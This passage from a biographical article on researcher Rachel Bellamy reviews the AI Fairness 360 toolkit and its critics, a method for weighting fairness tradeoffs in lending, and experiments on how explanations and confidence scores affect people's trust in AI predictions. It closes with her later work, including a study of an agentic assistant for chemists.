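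Developers of competing tools have found more specific faults. Researchers at George Mason University reported that 54 students balanced fairness and accuracy better with fairkit-learn, a tool the researchers had built on AIF360, than with AIF360 itself, which had no built-in way to compare tradeoffs among several metrics. *seeBias* (2025), which introduces another tool, notes that AIF360 and Fairlearn do not directly check calibration, meaning whether outcomes given a 70 percent chance occur 70 percent of the time in every group. More generally, *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) found that researchers and practitioners make substantial use of AIF360, but that the field still needs tools that are more flexible, better documented and easier to use.

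Bellamy and colleagues had conceded part of this at the start, writing that fairness "defies simple definition" and that their metrics covered only distributive justice, which concerns who gets which benefits. The toolkit did not address compensation for past harm, for example. IBM also advised people to use it only for allocating resources or assessing risk, where the protected attributes are well defined. These limits are sensible, but they do not help a user who copies the example code without reading about them.

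### Asking people which tradeoffs they want

In *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility*, Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney (2020) proposed asking policy makers what they want, then having a computer search for the model settings that best match their answers.

Their example is a lender that makes $2,000 on each repaid loan and loses $10,000 on each default, so it should approve only people whose chance of repaying is above about 83 percent. The team trained a model on the German credit data, in which people under 26 were less likely to have a good credit rating. They let the lender set separate cutoffs for younger and older applicants, and judged each pair of cutoffs by profit, statistical parity difference and a version of average odds difference that gives extra weight to bad loans.

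The policy maker first sees graphs of how these three measures affect one another, then compares them two at a time on a scale from 1 to 9. The comparisons use concrete amounts, $100 of profit per applicant and 0.1 on either fairness metric. A standard technique, the Analytic Hierarchy Process, turns the three answers into weights, and the policy maker is asked to reconsider if the answers conflict. Someone who rates profit and statistical parity equally, and each twice as important as the odds metric, gets weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

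The software then searches for the cutoffs with the lowest score:

score = −0.4 × (profit / 100) + 0.4 × (parity gap / 0.1) + 0.2 × (odds gap / 0.1)

The gaps are the absolute values of the two fairness metrics. The search also excludes any disparate impact below 0.8, a baseline from US employment guidelines, or above 1.25, the same imbalance in reverse. The table gives results for this person and three others with more extreme preferences.

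| Priority | Cutoff, younger | Cutoff, older | Profit per applicant | Statistical parity difference | Weighted odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 95.0% | 92.7% | $130 | −0.06 | 0.11 |
| Statistical parity | 84.4% | 85.9% | $40 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Odds | 50.9% | 47.4% | −$250 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Balanced | 95.1% | 94.6% | $110 | −0.01 | 0.14 |

With the balanced weights, the last row scores −0.12 and the most profitable row −0.06, so the software ranks the last row higher. A lender using it earns $20 less per applicant than the profit-seeking lender and nearly closes the gap in approval rates, but the odds metric gets slightly worse.

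This makes the value judgement visible and lets someone other than the programmer make it, which addresses part of the complaint about reducing fairness to numbers. The numbers are tentative because they come from only 200 test records. Zhang and colleagues had not yet tested the method with users and expected people to find the metrics hard to understand and compare. Setting separate cutoffs by age might also be illegal in some places.

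The method also begins after someone has decided what to measure and whom to ask. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) criticizes research that treats fairness and accuracy as inherently opposed and ignores the history behind the data. Answering the three questions would not lead a lender to ask why young people have worse credit ratings, or whether better information about them would make loans both fairer and more profitable.

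### Related projects and the toolkit today

Bellamy also contributed to AI Explainability 360, a 2019 toolkit of methods for explaining how models reach their predictions. Its paper's title begins "One explanation does not fit all", because a developer and a rejected applicant, for instance, need different things from an explanation. She and many others also wrote the paper on FactSheets, from the same year, which are documents in which the supplier of an AI service reports details such as its purpose, performance and safety for customers to examine.

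In July 2020, IBM moved AIF360 to LF AI, a part of the Linux Foundation that supports open-source AI projects. The toolkit is still available, now also for the programming language R, but it changes slowly. Its latest release, version 0.6.1, came out in April 2024, according to piwheels' *aif360*. In spring 2026, the software directory DepScope listed 219 open issues and November 2025 as the date of the last code update.

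In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) found that 53 percent of open-source fairness projects became inactive within three years, and that AIF360 was among those with the most followers. They also found that activity around tools for testing language models surged in 2023 and 2024. AIF360's first release came before that surge and was designed mainly for tables of records and yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals.

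## Experiments on explanation and trust, and later work, 2018 to 2026

AI Fairness 360 can measure how unequal a model's predictions are, but people who work with those predictions usually see them one at a time, without metrics. Bellamy and her IBM colleagues ran experiments on what these people notice. They tested explanations and confidence scores, both of which an application can show beside a prediction. An explanation can be local (the reasons for one prediction) or global (how the model works overall). A confidence score is the model's estimate of the probability that its prediction is right.

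### Judging whether a prediction is fair

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested four styles of explanation on 160 online workers in the United States. The workers read about software that helps a judge decide on bail by predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The team had built the model from the COMPAS records, using each defendant's race, age, type of charge, number of prior convictions and any juvenile convictions. Its predictions were correct about 67 percent of the time.

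Some workers saw predictions from a model trained on the raw records, and others from a model trained on records that the team had first altered with optimized pre-processing, one of the methods in AIF360. In the model trained on the raw records, being African American pushed a prediction towards reoffending, with a weight of 0.177. The processing changed that weight to −0.036, close to no effect.

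The team also looked for cases in which changing only the defendant's race would reverse the prediction. It found 23 in the raw test data, all close calls, with an average confidence of 52 percent. Each worker judged six defendants, two of them from this group. Workers first made their own prediction, then saw the software's prediction with one style of explanation, and rated the fairness of the software's method from 1 to 7.

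| Style | Type | What the worker saw |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Global | Plus and minus signs showing how much each detail counts in the model |
| Demographic | Global | For each detail, the percentage of past defendants who had the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | Local | The changes to this defendant's details that would reverse the prediction |
| Case | Local | The percentage of past defendants with identical details who had the predicted outcome |

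Workers rated the raw model less fair than the processed one, and the race-dependent cases less fair than the others. The difference in ratings between the two kinds of case was larger with local explanations, and largest with sensitivity explanations of the raw model. Of the four styles, only sensitivity explanations state explicitly that a different race would have changed the prediction.

There is good evidence of this for one pair of styles, but only suggestive evidence for local explanations in general. The sensitivity style exposed the race-dependent cases significantly better than the influence style (p = 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2 times in 100). Two other comparisons of a local style with a global one fell just short of the usual 5 percent threshold, both at p = 0.07.

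Dodge and colleagues had also expected the sensitivity style to stand out most on the raw model. Their first analysis did not support this (p = 0.66), and the effect became significant (p = 0.03) only when they accounted for each worker's view on using race to predict crime. Learning that race had been decisive sharply lowered ratings among workers who thought using it was unfair, but did not lower them among the roughly one third who considered it fair or were neutral.

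This result is believable, and it is awkward for anyone who hopes transparency will settle arguments about fairness, because an explanation can show what a model did without persuading anyone to object. But it is based on about 53 people, a third of the 160 participants, which leaves six or seven for each combination of model and explanation style. A larger study would need to confirm it.

Global explanations raised perceived fairness further among people who already trusted machine learning, but they may have reassured these people rather than given them insight. Case explanations got the lowest ratings. One worker complained that the software had compared the defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom just over half reoffended. For 16 percent of the test data, most of the identical people had the opposite outcome from the one predicted. Dodge and colleagues count this as a limitation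 of case explanations, although a worker who trusts a prediction less after seeing such weak support may be reacting sensibly.

The participants were not judges, and their answers had no real consequences. The researchers suggested combining global explanations, for assessing a model, with local ones, for checking individual cases. The study left out confidence scores because its design could not control for them.

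### Knowing when to trust the AI

In the next study, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) focused mainly on confidence scores. They wanted to improve trust calibration, which means relying on an AI more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong. This is different from increasing trust, since someone who accepts every prediction trusts the AI completely but relies on it even when it is likely to be wrong.

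In the first experiment, 72 online workers guessed whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight details about each person, such as age and occupation, and beside each detail, how many out of ten people who shared it earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more, gaining 5 cents for each correct final answer and losing 2 cents for each wrong one.

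Workers always guessed first. Then, depending on their group, they saw the AI's prediction, its confidence, both or neither, and chose between their own answer and the AI's. Those who could not see the prediction had to choose without knowing the AI's answer. The team drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of AI confidence between 50 and 100 percent. This gave the workers more hard cases than usual, and the AI was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent on ordinary test data.

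Without confidence scores, workers chose the AI's answer about equally often at every level of AI confidence. With the scores, they chose it much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80 percent, even when they had to choose without seeing its answer. Zhang and colleagues measured trust by these choices rather than by asking people how they felt, which makes the result more convincing.

Better calibration did not make the final answers more accurate. On their own, the workers were right 65 percent of the time and were less accurate than the AI in every confidence band. They mostly agreed with the AI already when its confidence was high, so trusting it more could improve accuracy only a little. When its confidence was low, they tended to get the same cases wrong as the AI did.

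Suppose, for example, that the AI has low confidence in 100 cases and gets 55 of them right. A worker who would get 52 right alone loses three correct answers by ignoring the AI, while an expert who would get 70 right gains 15. Both know equally well when to distrust the AI, but only the expert is more accurate than the AI in these cases.

The design made such an advantage unlikely. The figures that workers saw beside each detail came from the same data used to train the AI. The team tried to give half the workers an edge by removing marital status from their version of the AI and telling them so, but this reduced the AI's accuracy only from 84 to 83 percent, so the extra information was worth very little. The researchers' explanation of the result is persuasive, but they did not test it with people who had useful knowledge of their own.

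### What nine people can show

The second experiment had only nine new participants. Instead of a confidence score, they saw a local explanation, a bar chart showing how far each detail had pushed the prediction towards a higher or lower income. Zhang and colleagues compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen confidence scores and one that had seen only the AI's predictions.

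The nine participants accepted the AI's answers at about the same rate whether its confidence was high or low, much like the group that saw only its predictions. Their final accuracy was slightly, but not significantly, lower than the other groups'.

Nine people per group is enough to detect a very large effect, and the confidence scores did produce a significant one, but it is too few to rule out a moderate benefit. By a standard calculation, a difference between two groups this size must be about 1.4 standard deviations to have an 80 percent chance of being detected, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Collecting forty answers from each person makes that person's average more reliable but does not make up for having so few people. The nine who saw the chart also joined later and were not randomly assigned alongside the others. The experiment shows only that this chart had no dramatic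 effect on this task, not that local explanations do not help.

The chart's design is a likely reason. To recognize a low-confidence prediction, participants had to add up the bars on each side and notice that the totals nearly cancelled out. Many probably just checked whether the longest bar made sense. That bar was often marital status, which looked like a sensible reason whether the AI's confidence was high or low.

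This also helps reconcile the result with the fairness experiment, in which local explanations did make a difference. A sentence saying that a change of race would reverse the prediction draws attention to a specific problem, whereas people had to find the problem in the bar chart themselves.

The group also studied explanations for people who train models. In active learning, a model selects examples for a person to label, usually those from which it can learn most. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) had the model show its prediction and a local explanation with each request. The explanations helped annotators calibrate their trust and give richer feedback than a label alone. They also made the work more mentally demanding and drew annotators towards the model's answer, which is a particular problem in active learning because annotators are there to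 correct the model.

### What later studies add

Language models can now write their explanations in ordinary prose. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with university students to test whether this helps. They cite Spitzer and colleagues (2025) and Stringham and colleagues (2025) for the concern that fluent but wrong explanations can hide an AI's mistakes.

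The first experiment used visual puzzles, in which the solver works out a grid's missing panel. The 27 participants got 37.0 percent right alone and 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer. Then seeing an explanation left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8 percent, but made them more confident. In a second experiment with 100 people, neither explanations nor probabilities significantly improved accuracy compared with showing the AI's answer alone. Both results agree with the IBM findings on accuracy.

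The third experiment, with 80 people, had a very different result. It used verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and the researchers chose questions on which the AI was right exactly 60 percent of the time.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted it when right | Corrected it when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
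| AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Participants who read the AI's explanations outperformed the AI, which the IBM participants never did. A written argument about a verbal problem may be easier to check than a bar chart because the reader can compare each step with the question. These participants still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

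The probabilities did not help on these questions, and Cohen and colleagues note that the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues had warned in 2020 that their approach works only if confidence scores match how often the model is right, as theirs did. The comparison is limited because the 2026 experiments differed in the model and the quality of the explanations as well as the task. Still, it makes a general verdict for or against explanations hard to defend.

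### Chair of the Exploratory Computer Science Council

Bellamy taught courses on explainable AI and AI fairness with Liao, Zhang and Moninder Singh at CHI in 2020 and 2021. She also returned to studying programmers. The bibliography *Rachel K. E. Bellamy* lists two papers from 2020 on pair programming, in which two people write a program together. One is about how to design a conversational agent for pair programming, and the other is about whether machine learning could make it easier to do remotely.

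By late 2020 Bellamy had moved from managing her group to chairing the council. Her keynote biography from May 2021 gives her title as Principal Research Scientist. The council's portfolio included biologically inspired computation, artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can), distributed computing (in which many computers share a job), and socio-technical systems (in which people and technology depend on each other).

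She managed research in this role and may not have worked on all four subjects herself. Her own publications are closest to socio-technical systems.

She published less after 2021, though her patents continued to appear. Patent Leaderboard's *Rachel Katherine Emma Bellamy* lists 22 patents, 18 belonging to IBM and four to Apple. The latest, from February 2025, concerns building trust in autonomous agents and reducing the cost of overseeing them. Her co-inventors include Liao, Zhang and Houde. Patents often take years to issue, so the idea may date from her time managing the group.

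### An assistant for chemists

Bellamy's most recent known paper, *Designing an Agentic AI Assistant for Chemical Discovery* (Kunde, Houde and Bellamy, 2025), reports two small studies on how AI might help chemists find alternatives to "forever chemicals", or PFAS. These fluorine compounds have more than 200 kinds of use, including in making computer chips, but they are toxic, build up in living things and can last for 1,000 years or more.

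In the first, seven chemists at a large technology company looked for a fluorine-free superacid (an extremely strong acid) to replace one used in chip manufacturing. They thought aloud as they worked, as the IBM programmers had done in the foraging studies. They used an in-house tool for searching patents and molecules, and any other sources they chose, from specialist databases to Wikipedia.

The chemists began with huge lists of results, and each narrowed them down in a different way. Five stressed that they preferred to search by drawing part of a molecule. One worried that strict filters would remove nearly right molecules that a chemist could adapt. The chemists wanted to know where information came from, and many distrusted patents, which tend to obscure the details needed to make a substance. One took a long list of suppliers as a sign that a molecule was practical to make or buy.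 In the terms of Bellamy's earlier research, the list was a cue, although the paper does not use foraging theory.

Asked what an AI assistant should do, participants mentioned:

- helping to synthesize chemicals in the laboratory
- giving access to existing tools through conversation
- suggesting productive directions
- analysing and displaying data
- keeping track of requirements such as regulations

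The team turned these ideas into a storyboard and showed it to six of the same chemists. In the story, three colleagues ask an assistant to summarize their requirements, then search separately in different tools that all include the same assistant. One points to a promising molecule and asks for more like it. Another selects the fluorine in a drawing and asks for versions without it. The assistant collects everyone's choices in a shared space, where the group picks two molecules to make.

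The chemists liked being able to select a molecule and ask about "this" one. Bellamy's team at Apple had given students things to point to for much the same reason. The chemists also liked that the assistant suggested alternatives nobody in the group had considered.

Kunde and colleagues therefore proposed an agent, a system that can pursue a goal without instructions for every step. A team would state its goal and constraints once, and the agent would choose and run the chemistry software, some of which currently requires programming. It would show its sources, and scientists might also want to see its plan and how well its models perform. Kunde and colleagues said that working out how to manage all the requirements effectively "remains a challenge."

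The studies show that these chemists wanted a common assistant across their tools, but provide little evidence of how much independence they would accept, because the assistant in the storyboard they approved mostly responded to requests. The chemists were also reacting to pictures rather than using software. Dates in the mock-ups are from January 2023, which suggests that the ideas may be about two years older than the paper.

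The paper set one firm limit on the agent's independence, which was human oversight before it did anything in the physical world, because an automated laboratory might otherwise produce a toxic substance. Less risky actions could have more autonomy. This is a practical safeguard for one application, not a position on the dangers of much more capable AI. Searches up to December 2026 found no public statement by Bellamy on those dangers, though her council's portfolio included artificial general intelligence.

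The chemistry paper, from a set of workshops held in March 2025, lists her at IBM Research in Yorktown Heights, her latest confirmed post. It does not give her job title, and the most recent title with a date is from May 2021. The same searches found no work by her from 2026.
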